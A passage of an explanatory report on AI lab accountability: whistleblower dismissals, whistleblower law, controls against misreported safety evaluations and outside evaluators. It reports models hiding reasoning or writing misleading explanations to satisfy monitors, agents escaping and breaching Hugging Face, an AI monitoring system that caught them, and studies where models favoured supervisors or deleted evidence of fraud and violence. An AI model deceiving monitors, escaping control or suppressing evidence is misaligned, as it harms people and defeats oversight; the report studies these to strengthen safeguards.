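In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, the vice president who led its product policy team. She had told colleagues that she opposed a planned "adult mode" for ChatGPT and thought the company's safeguards against child exploitation material were too weak, according to Landymore in *OpenAI Fires Top Safety Exec Who Opposed ChatGPT's "Adult Mode"*. OpenAI accused her of sex discrimination against a male colleague, which she called "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised, according to Thubron (2026) in *OpenAI executive who opposed ChatGPT "adult mode" fired over sex discrimination claim*. Neither article mentions a lawsuit or an independent finding.

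When someone loses her job soon after raising a concern, the timing is only weak evidence that the concern was the reason, because people in these roles raise concerns all the time. Korbak had been raising them for months, so a dismissal on almost any date would have followed one. Beiermeister's job was to set rules for products, which included objecting to some of them.

A better test is how the company treats people who break the same rule but haven't criticised the company. If ten employees opened an executive's email by accident and only the safety researcher was fired, her concerns probably contributed to the decision, but they probably didn't if all ten were fired. Only the company has the disciplinary records, and it may have good reasons not to release them, such as protecting the other nine employees' privacy. Messages between the people who made the decision would also help, especially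 any sent before the alleged violation was discovered.

A court can sometimes force a company to hand over such records. Law360's *Former XAI Engineer Says He Was Fired Over Safety Warnings* covers a lawsuit in California by a former engineer at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company. He says xAI fired him after he repeatedly warned about safety, bias and other risks in its chatbot, Grok. This is an allegation, but a lawsuit gives both sides a chance to test it. Many such disputes are never tested in court, because the parties settle or an employment contract requires private arbitration.

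The dismissals can deter other people from reporting even if OpenAI was right. Take a tester who values reporting at $250,000 and expects it to cost $200,000. After the dismissals, she can't tell whether the three did something she would never do or just annoyed an executive. If she raises her estimate of *r* only from 10 to 15 per cent, the expected cost becomes $300,000 and she no longer reports. Vague rules have a similar effect, since someone who doesn't know which conversations with METR would get her fired may avoid all of them.

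The three researchers, who had an obvious interest in saying so, warned in their letter that former colleagues had become afraid to speak. OpenAI could reduce that fear by writing down exactly what staff may share with an evaluator and letting someone independent check whether the dismissals followed the rules in force at the time. Neither step would require publishing anyone's personnel file.

### Going to the press

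About seven weeks later, more than two dozen people spoke to a reporter about the dangers of unreleased models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) described a debate at both companies over whether they could ever safely release their most powerful systems, or should train new ones at all. Sources said some models had hidden their reasoning or written misleading explanations to satisfy human monitors. Employees and researchers also said they feared executives would choose profits over safety.

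An employer would struggle to identify or punish more than two dozen sources who spoke to a journalist, and none of them had to trust an internal channel. The journalist's report also got attention quickly. Representative Greg Casar said that the public deserved to hear directly from these employees, according to IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*.

But the same anonymity makes the claims hard to check. Readers don't know which models the sources meant, how many had seen the test results themselves, or how many worked at each company. Some sources were outside the companies. They also disagreed, with some expecting researchers to solve the problem and others wanting to stop training. OpenAI replied that it had adopted safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said it might hold models back "even when it costs us" and pointed to its delayed training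 run.

Mills's report is good evidence that many people close to the companies are worried. It is much weaker evidence of suppression, because nobody in it describes a finding that an executive kept from someone entitled to it. A source who described such a finding would give the public more to act on but would also be easier to identify.

### What the law protects

Ordinary US whistleblower law mostly protects people who report illegal conduct, but many dangers of AI models don't involve any. Sayidali and colleagues point out that an employee who had warned a government agency in advance about the Hugging Face attack might not have had clear protection. California has passed a law to close part of this gap, Congress is considering another, and the European Union has extended its general whistleblower rules to AI.

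| Law | Whom it protects | What they may report | To whom |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Employees who assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of the act | Managers, colleagues with power to investigate, the state attorney general and federal authorities |
| Proposed US AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Current and former employees and contractors | Security lapses, violations of federal law and failures to respond to serious dangers | The employer, regulators, law enforcement and Congress |
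| EU Whistleblower Directive | Workers, contractors, former staff and job applicants | Breaches of certain EU laws, including the AI Act | The employer, public authorities and, in some cases, the public |

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to give covered employees an anonymous internal channel for reports, to update the employee who made a report every month on the investigation, and to inform officers and directors of reports at least quarterly. A director accused of wrongdoing doesn't receive the report about herself. If an employee sues and shows that her report contributed to her dismissal, the developer has to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway. That rule matters in disputes like those at OpenAI because the company holds most of the evidence.

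Critics think the law covers too few people and too few dangers. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, wrote that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards. Sayidali and colleagues object to the definition of a catastrophic risk, which requires more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. However, the law also protects reports that a developer has violated the act, which forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. A tester could therefore report a developer's false claim about a model's hacking ability without showing that a disaster was close.

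In the imagined case, an engineer discovers that the head of infrastructure has given the safety team's chips to a product team. She runs servers and doesn't assess risks, so SB 53's whistleblower rules probably don't cover her. California's general whistleblower law would protect her if she reasonably believed that the diversion broke a law, but breaking a public promise may not be illegal. Korbak's warnings to managers might qualify for protection, but SB 53 doesn't protect disclosures to journalists or to METR, which is a private organisation.

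The federal bill would protect more people. Luskin explains in *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* that a whistleblower would need to act in good faith but would not have to prove that anyone had broken the law. The Senate text (U.S. Congress, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*) defines a security vulnerability as a lapse that could let someone acquire AI technology "by theft or other means". The House version on Congress.wiki would ban dismissal, blacklisting and harassment. Sayidali and colleagues add that the bill would protect internal reports and stop companies from forcing these disputes into arbitration, but it would not pay rewards.

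Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025. His office lists 22 groups that back it and blames restrictive severance and confidentiality agreements for discouraging disclosures, as in the dispute over Daniel Kokotajlo's equity (*Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act*). In late September 2026 Grassley tried to pass the bill quickly by unanimous consent, but it was still pending in early November, according to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). He and Senator Chris Coons had also proposed similar protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. If neither passes before the current Congress ends in January 2027, supporters will have to start again.

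Another federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set safety rules for the most capable models and could affect the California law. Saxena (2026) reports in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* that the bill would bring state laws on frontier safety under federal control. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026) note in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* that a revised version would override only less strict state laws. Whether SB 53's whistleblower rules would survive depends on the final text.

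Unlike either American law, the EU directive can protect someone who goes public if the authorities fail to act in time, or if she reasonably believes there is an imminent danger to the public. Once she shows that she made a report and suffered for it, the employer must prove that it treated her that way for other reasons. Since August 2026 these protections have applied to reports about breaches of the AI Act, and the European AI Office accepts anonymous reports. But the protections work through the laws of member states, so a tester employed in San Francisco would probably struggle to use them against her employer.

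### What the developers promise

OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy*, published in 2024, bans retaliation, provides an anonymous hotline and recognises employees' right to go to government agencies. Under the *Preparedness Framework*, employees can also use the policy to report that the company isn't following its safety rules, and OpenAI promises to investigate.

In the 2024 version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy*, Anthropic promised an anonymous way to report breaches of the policy and protection from retaliation. It also promised that non-disparagement clauses would not stop current or former staff from raising safety concerns or disclosing that such a clause exists. Complaints about the Responsible Scaling Officer can go to a board member, but this helps less when the chief executive and the board want the same finding hidden.

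Google and Meta have general codes of conduct that ban retaliation and offer helplines. The codes cover far more people than just the safety teams, but a helpline built for complaints about harassment or expenses may not have anyone who can judge whether a tester has thrown out a valid run. If nobody can understand a report, its *a* is low, no matter how well the company protects the person who made it.

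Staff can't estimate their chances from a policy alone. A developer could help by publishing how many safety reports it received each year, how many led to a change, how long the investigations took, and how many of the people who reported still worked there a year later. A small company might have to combine several years of figures to avoid identifying anyone. An employee deciding whether to report a missing test run would then have some evidence about *a* and *r* besides the last dismissal she read about.

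## Internal controls and the evidence for them

A colleague will report a missing test run only if she notices it and is willing to take the risk of reporting it. A company can also set up controls that work when nobody speaks up. The table lists eight such controls and the term of Becker's inequality that each one changes.

| Control | Conduct it addresses | What it changes | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
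| Ledger of safety staff and compute | Diversion | Detection | Time to label and check jobs |
| Registered test plans | Misreporting | Detection | A few days for each test |
| Records of every run | Misreporting and suppression | Detection and moral cost | Storage and security |
| Repeating a random sample of tests | Misreporting | Detection | Staff and compute for each repeat |
| Separating testing from release decisions | Misreporting and suppression | Gain | Slower decisions |
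| Written dissent that reaches the board | Suppression | Detection | Directors' time |
| Internal audit that reports to the board | All three | Detection | A permanent team with technical skills |
| Deferred pay, clawbacks and no launch bonuses | All three | Gain and loss | Higher pay to attract staff |

Nobody seems to have tested these controls in an experiment at an AI developer. The closest evidence comes from drug trials, village roads, restaurants and fraud investigations, and there is hardly any evidence for some of the eight controls.

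### Checking promised resources against use

In the imagined case of the missing chips, the dashboard hid the safety team's loss. A ledger would take its figures from the scheduler, the software that assigns jobs to chips. If the company has 10,000 chips, the tenth promised to safety work comes to about 730,000 chip-hours a month. If safety jobs used only 210,000 chip-hours, the ledger would show the shortfall, whatever the dashboard showed.

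Someone could falsify the ledger by labelling product jobs as safety work. To catch this, an auditor can pick 20 jobs labelled as safety work at random and ask researchers what each was for. If a fifth of the labels are false, the sample has a 99 per cent chance of including at least one. Staff time is harder to check, because a person can be listed on the safety team while spending her days on a product launch.

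The compute ledger must also record which chips each job ran on, because an hour on an older chip provides less computation. The board must receive a copy, since a ledger that only the chief executive reads is no safeguard if the chief executive approved the transfer of compute away from safety work.

### Registering the test plan

A registered plan states which version of the model the team will test, with which tools and how many times. It also sets the scoring rule, the danger threshold and what happens if the software crashes. The team can still change the plan later, but readers will see the change because someone outside the team keeps a dated copy of the original.

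Medicine has used trial registration for decades. *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased* (Kaplan and Irvin, 2015) examined 55 large trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease, all funded by a US government institute. Of the 30 trials published before 2000, none was registered before publication, and 17 found a significant benefit on their main outcome. All 25 later trials were registered before publication, and only 2 found a benefit.

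Twelve of the 25 registered trials found a significant benefit on some other heart-related measure. If the researchers had been free to choose their main outcome afterwards, they could have claimed success in almost half of the trials. Luck could explain many of those 12 results. A useless drug has about a 2.5 per cent chance of looking beneficial on any one measure, so a trial with 25 independent measures has a 47 per cent chance of at least one false success.

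The study shows only a correlation, because it compares two periods and much else changed between them. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out one other explanation, that later trials compared new drugs with better alternatives, because about 60 per cent of trials used placebos in both periods. But later drugs may have had less room for improvement. Also, 18 of the 25 registered trials had started before the public registry opened in 2000, so their researchers must have registered them partway through.

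Other evidence casts doubt on the value of registration. *Association of trial registration with the results and conclusions of published trials* found that registered trials of new cancer drugs were as likely to favour the drug as unregistered ones. Registration may therefore do little unless somebody compares the published report with the registered plan.

Developers testing a model for danger hope to find none, whereas drug researchers usually hope to find an effect. If registering test plans in advance works for danger tests, it should therefore increase the number of alarming results. Registration also has to allow for unplanned work, because bringing out a model's full ability involves trying things that nobody planned. A tester who finds a better set-up halfway through should use it and report the planned and unplanned results separately. The control fails if testers can run the test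 privately, see the score and then register a plan that suits it.

### Records that nobody can quietly edit

Testing software can keep insiders from hiding test runs by saving every run from the moment it starts. It can also give each run a fingerprint, a short code calculated from the run's contents and the previous run's fingerprint. If anyone later changes or deletes a run, the fingerprints after it no longer match. The company can send the latest fingerprint to an outside auditor every night, so that even its administrators can't rewrite the whole chain unnoticed.

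Logs are cheap to store, but a log of a test on pathogens may contain dangerous information and needs tight security. The log also misses runs on machines that don't use it, so the company has to stop staff from loading the model anywhere runs aren't logged. A complete record may increase people's moral reluctance to lie as well as the chance of detection, as Abeler and colleagues' computerised draws suggest.

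Some evidence on records of this kind comes from restaurants. *Cleaning House* (Pierce, Snow and McAfee, 2013) studied 392 restaurants from five US chains that installed software to search sales records for theft by waiters. Managers got a weekly report of the most blatant cases. Identifiable theft fell by about $24 a week per restaurant (22 per cent), and revenue rose by about $2,975 (7 per cent).

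The order in which restaurants got the software depended mostly on where the vendor's installation team was that week, so the researchers could compare restaurants that had the software with similar ones still waiting for it. This makes the study stronger evidence than an ordinary correlation, but it is weaker than a randomised experiment because the researchers didn't choose the order at random.

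Most of the improvement came from existing staff changing their behaviour. Managers seem to have fired few people, which fits Nagin's view that the certainty of being caught matters more than the severity of punishment. The rise in revenue was more than a hundred times the fall in identifiable theft. Either the software stopped a lot of theft it couldn't identify, or waiters worked harder for tips once stealing became riskier.

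Testers don't earn tips as restaurant staff do, so a developer may need to reward careful testing to get the same response. The restaurant software also checked for tricks that managers already knew. A run log can show that a run is missing, but it can't easily show that a tester made only a half-hearted attempt to bring out the model's abilities.

Better logs also raise only one of the three probabilities in the earlier deterrence example. If they raise the chance that a check exposes a false report from 50 to 90 per cent, the overall chance of detection rises from 5 to 9 per cent. The tester is deterred only if she expects at least a 15 per cent chance of detection, so someone would also have to check more reports.

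### Repeating tests at random

Checking 40 per cent of reports instead of 20 would raise the detection probability to 18 per cent. For some reports, a second team could repeat the whole test, which is expensive but can also expose honest mistakes.

A single repeat may not expose a tester who runs a test five times and publishes only the lowest score. If each run has a standard error of 3 points, her published score will be about 3.5 points too low on average, but two honest runs often differ by more than that. Repeating many of her tests makes the bias easier to detect. If she had reported honestly and a second team repeated 16 of her tests, the average gap between her scores and theirs would have a standard error of about 1.1 points, so an average shortfall of 3.5 points would be very unlikely to be chance.

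The best experiment on random checks, reported in Olken's *Monitoring Corruption* (2007), covered 608 Indonesian villages that were about to build roads with public money. Government auditors normally visited about 4 per cent of such projects. Olken randomly chose some of the villages, and officials there learned before construction began that their project was certain to be audited.

Engineers measured theft independently of the auditors by digging samples out of the finished roads, estimating what the materials and labour had cost, and comparing the total with the village's accounts. Olken's team also built four short test roads to find out how much sand and rock is lost when nobody steals any. In villages with the normal chance of an audit, 27.7 per cent of the road money was missing, compared with 19.2 per cent where an audit was certain.

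The estimated effect depends somewhat on the analysis. For the roads alone, one version gave only 4.8 percentage points, which could be due to chance. When Olken included related works such as culverts and retaining walls, every version gave about 9 points.

The threat of an audit seems to have mattered more than the auditors' corrections, because villages audited during construction did no better than those audited only afterwards. Almost a fifth of the money still disappeared where officials knew the auditors were coming. Auditors found faults in 90 per cent of the villages, but most were procedural, such as missing receipts, which don't prove theft. Audits worked best where the village head faced re-election within two years and had more to lose. Officials who expected an audit also gave more project jobs to their relatives, which the auditors didn't examine.

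The experiment is strong evidence that people in real jobs steal less when they expect a check. It is weaker evidence about an internal second team, because the Indonesian auditors came from outside the village, while a developer's second team works for the same executives as the first. The move towards hiring relatives suggests that testers who expect their tests to be repeated may take shortcuts where the second team doesn't look. Olken judged the audits cost-effective, but repeating a large AI evaluation may cost far more than a village audit.

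Adding one check can also weaken another. Olken had tried inviting villagers to meetings where officials accounted for the money, with little effect on average. Gonzalez, Harvey and Tzachrista built on his experiment in *Monitoring Corruption* (2020) and found that greater participation reduced missing spending, but only in villages without an audit. They argue that people monitor less when they know a credible audit is coming. Colleagues at an AI developer might similarly stop questioning each other's results if they trust the second team to catch everything.

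### Who decides, and what the board hears

When testing is separate from release decisions, the head of testing doesn't report to the executive who wants the launch, and the team's signed results go directly to the people who decide whether to release. Testers then gain less from a reassuring score, because their boss no longer has a launch date to meet. The separation works less well if both chains of command lead to a chief executive who wants the same date.

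Outsiders can struggle to tell whether a company has this separation. The Financial Times reported that OpenAI had disbanded its preparedness team, which assessed catastrophic risks, in July 2026, but OpenAI says the team still exists (Constantin 2026, *OpenAI preparedness team*). The team's name matters less than who sets its members' pay and whether a product manager can change their report.

A rule on written dissent lets any tester or reviewer attach a signed objection to a report, and forbids managers from editing or removing it before the board reads it. The rule requires almost no resources. It would have helped at OpenAI, where emailed warnings about monitoring reached executives but may never have reached directors. The rule fails if people are afraid to sign, or if company lawyers advise them to keep concerns out of writing. Directors may also get so many objections that they skim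 them, and few can judge whether a scoring rule is sound.

An internal audit team can judge safety work for the board if it includes people who can read test logs. Its independence depends on the board hiring its head and setting its budget. Otherwise, the chief executive can leave it understaffed or replace its head after an awkward finding.

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) asks its members about frauds they have investigated. Its report *Occupational Fraud 2026* covers 2,402 cases from 143 countries and territories. Organisations with an internal audit department discovered the fraud after a median of 12 months, compared with 18 months at those without one. Organisations that used surprise audits discovered it after a median of 8 months, compared with 16 months at those that did not, and their median loss was half as large.

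These correlations don't establish that the controls shorten frauds. Organisations with a code of conduct also took 12 months to discover a fraud, against 18 for the rest. Since a code of conduct isn't a way of detecting fraud, the figures probably reflect in part that well-run organisations have more controls of every kind. The cases also include only discovered frauds. Surprise audits may uncover many small, recent frauds that other organisations never notice, which would lower the median even if no fraud ended sooner.

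Fraud by executives lasted a median of 23 months, nearly three times as long as fraud by ordinary employees, and the median loss was $475,000, compared with $50,000 for employees. Executives have access to more money, which explains some of the gap in losses. In about a fifth of cases at every level of seniority, investigators said the main weakness was people overriding controls that already existed.

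### Pay that the company can take back

In the earlier example, a tester whose deception came to light after three years could lose only $500,000 of her $2 million in shares, because the rest had vested. A clawback, which lets the company reclaim pay it has already given, would put the whole $2 million at risk again. If the chance of detection is 20 per cent, her expected sanction would rise from $100,000 to $400,000 before discounting. Delaying her pay has a similar effect. Dropping launch bonuses instead reduces what she gains from a clean result.

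Deferring pay also makes honesty more expensive when leaders want a false report. If deferral raises the amount a witness could lose from $2 million to $3 million, a 10 per cent chance of retaliation means an expected loss of $300,000 instead of $200,000. OpenAI's threat to Daniel Kokotajlo's vested shares shows that a company can use its control over pay against critics. A clawback for misreporting therefore needs a narrow trigger, such as a finding by the board's auditors that someone knowingly gave a false result, and the accused must be able to answer the charge.

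A developer that adopts deferral and clawbacks when its rivals do not may lose recruits to companies that let staff keep their shares. The case for using these rules in safety work rests mainly on the kind of reasoning that Becker, Holmström and Milgrom used, so their effect is much less certain than that of audits.

### What the developers have in place

OpenAI and Anthropic each have something close to a few of these controls. OpenAI sets score thresholds in advance, which is one part of a registered plan, and its Safety Advisory Group partly separates testing from release.

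Anthropic comes closer on written dissent, because staff comments go to the board with each Risk Report. Many of its staff can also read the full report, so they are better placed to notice an omission than OpenAI's staff, who can request only a summary.

OpenAI's newest controls mostly apply to models rather than people. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes its use of sandboxes (closed environments for running a model), blocking safeguards and monitoring. OpenAI now monitors all its frontier evaluations and all its frontier reinforcement learning runs, in which models learn by trial and error, according to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*. Records from this monitoring could also help someone check a tester's report, if testers and their managers can't alter them.

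Google DeepMind and Meta also publish safety frameworks that set danger thresholds and describe internal review. Outsiders can use these documents to compare what the four companies promise, but not to check whether a particular company logs every run, repeats tests or passes on objections unedited. They can check whether Anthropic has published a Risk Report on time and marked its redactions. They may soon learn more about OpenAI. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reported in November 2026 that four outside groups are getting access to some of the company's evaluation data and monitoring systems.

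### AI systems as reviewers

OpenAI already uses AI models to review other models. In the monitoring system Business Today described, software first looks for suspicious patterns in a model's internal activity. Reviewer models then examine its reasoning and tool use, and investigative agents can read the full transcript and decide whether to call a human. When OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face attack, the system raised an alert about 30 minutes after the agents escaped, more than 30 hours before they breached Hugging Face. This was an easy test because OpenAI already knew what had happened. In a new incident that September, the system flagged a breach within 15 minutes.

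A developer could use similar reviewers to compare every safety report with its run log. If the reviewers caught half of the false reports and the company acted on only half of those, the detection probability in the earlier example would be 25 per cent. But the company writes the reviewers' instructions, and two studies from 2026 suggest that some models give too much weight to what their superiors want.

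*Loyalty Capture* (So and Imas, 2026) asked eight models how much of a project's budget a fictional company should keep. The company's chief executive would get a $250,000 bonus if operating income reached $9.8 million. In some trials the forecast was just above that target, and in others it was $30,000 short, so cutting the project could secure the bonus. Two sentences told the model whether it reported to the chief executive, the board or an outside auditor. Every version of the instructions asked for objective advice.

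In 5,757 trials, models reporting to the chief executive recommended cutting an extra 8.1 per cent of the budget when the bonus was at stake. The increase was 3.5 percentage points for models reporting to the board and 4.3 for those reporting to the auditor. When the project couldn't affect the bonus, the recommended cut did not detectably change.

The 4.3-point increase under the auditor could partly be a reasonable response to a company missing its target. The 3.8-point gap between the chief executive and the auditor is the better measure of loyalty, but the evidence for it is borderline (one-sided *p* = 0.065). A follow-up with four models gave firmer support. Their responses shifted by 12.2 points when the bonus went to their own supervisor and by 4.2 points when it went to another executive.

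Three of the eight models showed no significant response under the chief executive. After pilot tests, So and Imas had chosen the panel partly to include models they expected to respond. Most of the models were small or fairly old by the time of the study. In a later experiment, they left out one model after seeing its unusual results. Excluding it raised the gap from 4.2 to 7.8 points. They disclosed the exclusion and reported both figures, as safety testers should also do.

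Telling the models to consider all stakeholders made little difference. Telling them that the bonus was a conflict of interest and must not influence their advice cut the response from 9.7 to 1.9 points. A company that uses an AI to review safety reports can go further by not telling it who gains from a launch, since it doesn't need that information to compare a report with a log.

Rivasseau (2026), in *I must delete the evidence*, tested a much cruder scenario, in which 16 models were each told that they were monitoring staff messages at a fictional bank. He instructed them to protect the bank's profits, obey its chief executive and delete messages that might expose it to liability. The messages showed that an employee had found evidence of fraud, gone to meet the chief executive in the basement and then written that he was stuck there, bleeding. The chief executive then asked the model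 to delete everything the employee had sent that day.

Rivasseau ran the scenario ten times with each of 16 models. The models suppressed evidence in 105 of the 160 runs. Twelve models did so in at least half of their runs, and seven did so in all ten. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude Sonnet 4, o3 and GPT-5.2 never did, and GPT-5.2 tried to get help for the employee in every run.

The prompt strongly encouraged deletion, so these rates don't show how often a model would hide evidence in ordinary work. All 160 runs also used the same story. The four models that refused may have recognised it as a test, because it resembled an experiment that Anthropic had already published. In earlier trials, Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes complied when the signs of violence were more subtle. A missing test run is much harder to notice than a bleeding employee, so refusal in this scenario is weak evidence that a model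 would object to a misleading safety report.

Neither study compared models with people, but Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment with auditors suggests that people have the same weakness. A developer can test an AI reviewer more easily than a person, by giving it the same report and log hundreds of times and changing only who it reports to. The developer should also leave the simplest checks to ordinary software. A short program can count the runs in a log and compare the total with the report, and its result won't depend on who the supervisor is.

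### An evaluation lead with a launch on Monday

Suppose an evaluation lead has to report on a model's hacking ability by Friday because the company wants to launch it on Monday. Her registered plan is to run the same 100 tasks with three sets of tools and use the highest score. The danger threshold is 50. The model completes 38 tasks with basic tools, 44 with standard tools and 53 with the full set. During the full-tools round, the software crashed on 12 tasks, and her team restarted them, as the plan allowed. She decides that this round was unstable, leaves it out and reports a highest score of 44.

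She may sincerely believe that the crashes spoiled the result. But the model completed only 5 of the 12 restarted tasks, and it completed 48 of the other 88, or 55 per cent. The score drops below 50 per cent only if she counts the crashes as failures, which the plan had ruled out before anyone knew the score.

On Friday afternoon, a program that compares the plan with the report could flag that one of the three rounds is missing from the report. The run log would then show that the round scored 53 and that she called it unstable only after seeing the score. With these two controls, the company could catch the omission before the launch at very little cost.

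Repeating the test might not catch it. A second team that samples 40 per cent of tests would probably skip this one. If the team did repeat the test but used only the tools named in her report, it would get about 44 and seem to confirm her result. The team has to work from the registered plan instead.

Separating testing from release wouldn't reveal the missing round either, since the people deciding on release would see only the 44. But it might have prevented the omission if the person pressing for Monday then had no say in her promotion. An engineer who restarted the crashed tasks could attach a written dissent if he saw the report in time. Internal auditors might find the problem months later, and a clawback would then cost her money. If she was so short of time because someone had taken half of her team's chips, a ledger might show that.

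Deadline pressure should have its own remedy. Of the warning signs ACFE tracks, "excessive pressure from within the organization" was associated with the highest median fraud loss, $532,000, according to its summary. This is another correlation, and such pressure may simply be more common in senior jobs, where frauds are larger. Still, the company could adopt a rule that automatically delays the launch when a planned test is incomplete or needs repeating. The evaluation lead could then report the 53, describe the crashes and get two more days to rerun the round.

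If the chief executive had told her to drop the full-tools round, the plan, the log and the report would disagree in the same way, but the people who noticed would work for him. The log would be useful against him only if someone he couldn't dismiss already had a copy.

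## Outside evaluators and legal penalties

An executive who orders staff to leave out a bad result has power over the reviewers, the logs and the jobs of everyone who noticed. Outside evaluators and regulators don't work for the executive, and they can run checks the executive would never fund.

Outsiders can also help when the evidence has to stay secret. Apollo Research, a nonprofit that tests models for deceptive behaviour, has argued that a third party can examine the material and publish only its conclusion. The public then has to trust the third party, which the developer usually chooses.

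### Why a hired evaluator may go easy

Suppose an evaluation firm makes a profit of $2 million a year from a developer and expects to keep the contract for five years. A harsh report that raises the chance of losing the contract by 30 percentage points has an expected cost of $3 million. A soft report could lose the firm $20 million of other business if people found out. If the chance of that is 5 per cent, the expected cost is $1 million, so the firm expects to make more money by writing the soft report.

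An outside firm can favour the company that hires it even if nobody at the firm is corrupt. In Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman's experiment, auditors favoured the company they believed had hired them, although they had no contract to lose.

A nonprofit that works for free has no fee at stake, but the developer can still decide not to invite it back. That would be a large loss for an evaluator whose whole purpose is to study the most capable models. Its reputation gives it a reason to be strict, since a developer gains little from the approval of an evaluator nobody trusts. But leniency hurts its reputation only if someone finds out, and very few people see the evidence.

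### The pollution auditors of Gujarat

The best evidence on hired auditors comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Gujarat requires industrial plants that could pollute heavily to have an environmental audit every year. Under the ordinary system, each plant chose and paid its auditor, who measured the plant's emissions and reported them to the state regulator. The regulator could order a plant to close.

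Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan worked with the regulator to test a different system, described in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013). They randomly moved about half of 473 plants to the new system for two years and left the rest under the existing one.

Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, so a plant could no longer choose a lenient one. A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit. Independent engineers remeasured the same pollutants at a random sample of the audited plants. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

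In the ordinary audits, auditors missed or hid nearly nine in ten violations. They reported that 7 per cent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles in the smoke), when the true share was 59 per cent. Many of their readings were just below the limit, which suggests that they made some of them up.

Under the new rules, auditors were 80 per cent less likely to report falsely that a plant met the standard. Firms that audited plants in both groups during the same period reported more honestly under the new rules than under the old ones. The difference therefore came largely from the incentives rather than from replacing bad auditors with good ones.

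By the end, emissions at plants under the new system were also 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the others. Most of the reduction came from the worst polluters, which faced the greatest risk of penalties once the regulator received accurate readings.

The researchers randomly chose which plants got the changes and measured pollution themselves, so their results are much stronger evidence than the correlations behind most internal controls. But those plants got all the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. If the rechecks produced most of the effect, assigning auditors at random would achieve much less without them.

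AI evaluation has adopted very little of this. Anthropic and OpenAI each choose their own evaluators. Some nonprofits work without a fee, which removes the developer's payment but doesn't replace it with payment from an independent source. Neither company seems to have arranged for a second outside team to recheck a random sample of the first team's work, or for evaluators to earn more when they are accurate.

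Some of these changes would be hard to copy. An emissions reading is a physical measurement, so competent engineers should get about the same number, but two competent teams testing a model may honestly get different scores because one found a better way to elicit its abilities. Drawing lots also requires a pool of qualified evaluators, and only a handful of organisations can do this work. Still, developers could pay into a common fund, and a neutral body could assign even four or five evaluators by lot and have one of them repeat part of another's work without warning.

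### Anthropic's three levels of access

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to bring outside evaluators into the company and said they should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But in *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*, a Reuters investigation carried by The Indian Express, two people familiar with the talks said that on 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI were still seeking strict control over publication. One of them said that Anthropic's position had softened by 8 October. Anthropic replied that the description didn't fit all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking to approve the full text of reports.

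On 15 October Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a team from METR had begun to receive "employee-like access". This makes them embedded evaluators, outside assessors who work inside a developer with access close to an employee's. According to a Reuters report republished by NDTV, six METR staff have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of the models.

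Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that Anthropic encourages its staff to share information with METR's team as they would with a colleague who works on alignment risks. The company withholds architectural details because METR also works with other developers, but says it will generally try to share them when the stakes justify it. METR's other researchers can't see the embedded team's work, even if they collaborate with Anthropic on something else.

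Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or company practices. It can require redactions only in narrow categories agreed beforehand. If METR thinks a redaction hides too much, it can object publicly without revealing what was removed.

METR has the highest of Anthropic's three levels of access for outside evaluators. Evaluators at the lowest level carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Those at the middle level see more and can publish without approval, subject to redactions they can publicly dispute. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is at the lowest level and is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August Risk Report. Anthropic says it will consider giving SecureBio more rights after the review. This is a reasonable way to build trust with a new partner, but it also gives SecureBio a reason to please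 Anthropic during the review.

Anthropic compares the arrangement to bank supervision, in which regulators place examiners inside large banks, but concedes that the comparison is imperfect. The biggest difference is that bank examiners work for the regulator, so a bank can't choose or dismiss them.

The objection to Accenture, the consulting company Anthropic named as its first embedded evaluator, is that it has financial ties to Anthropic. Anthropic pays Accenture directly for its work, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, and the two have run a joint business group since they announced a partnership in December 2025. A group of evaluators wrote in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant commercial business with the developers they assess.

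Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic's fees, so it may technically meet that rule. But an Accenture partner whose bonus comes from selling Claude to clients has little reason to welcome a damning report from colleagues. Faculty, the part of Accenture that will do the evaluations, could reduce this conflict of interest by keeping its budget and promotions separate from the joint business group.

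METR has less of a financial conflict of interest. Under an unpaid agreement, it recently assessed whether Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, though Anthropic could review and edit the summary before METR approved the final text. For its earlier review of an Anthropic Risk Report, METR (2026) published its original review and an updated one that anticipated Anthropic's revisions, with an appendix on the differences. Readers can therefore see what METR thought before the company responded. Other developers could adopt this practice with little effort.

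### OpenAI's four assessors

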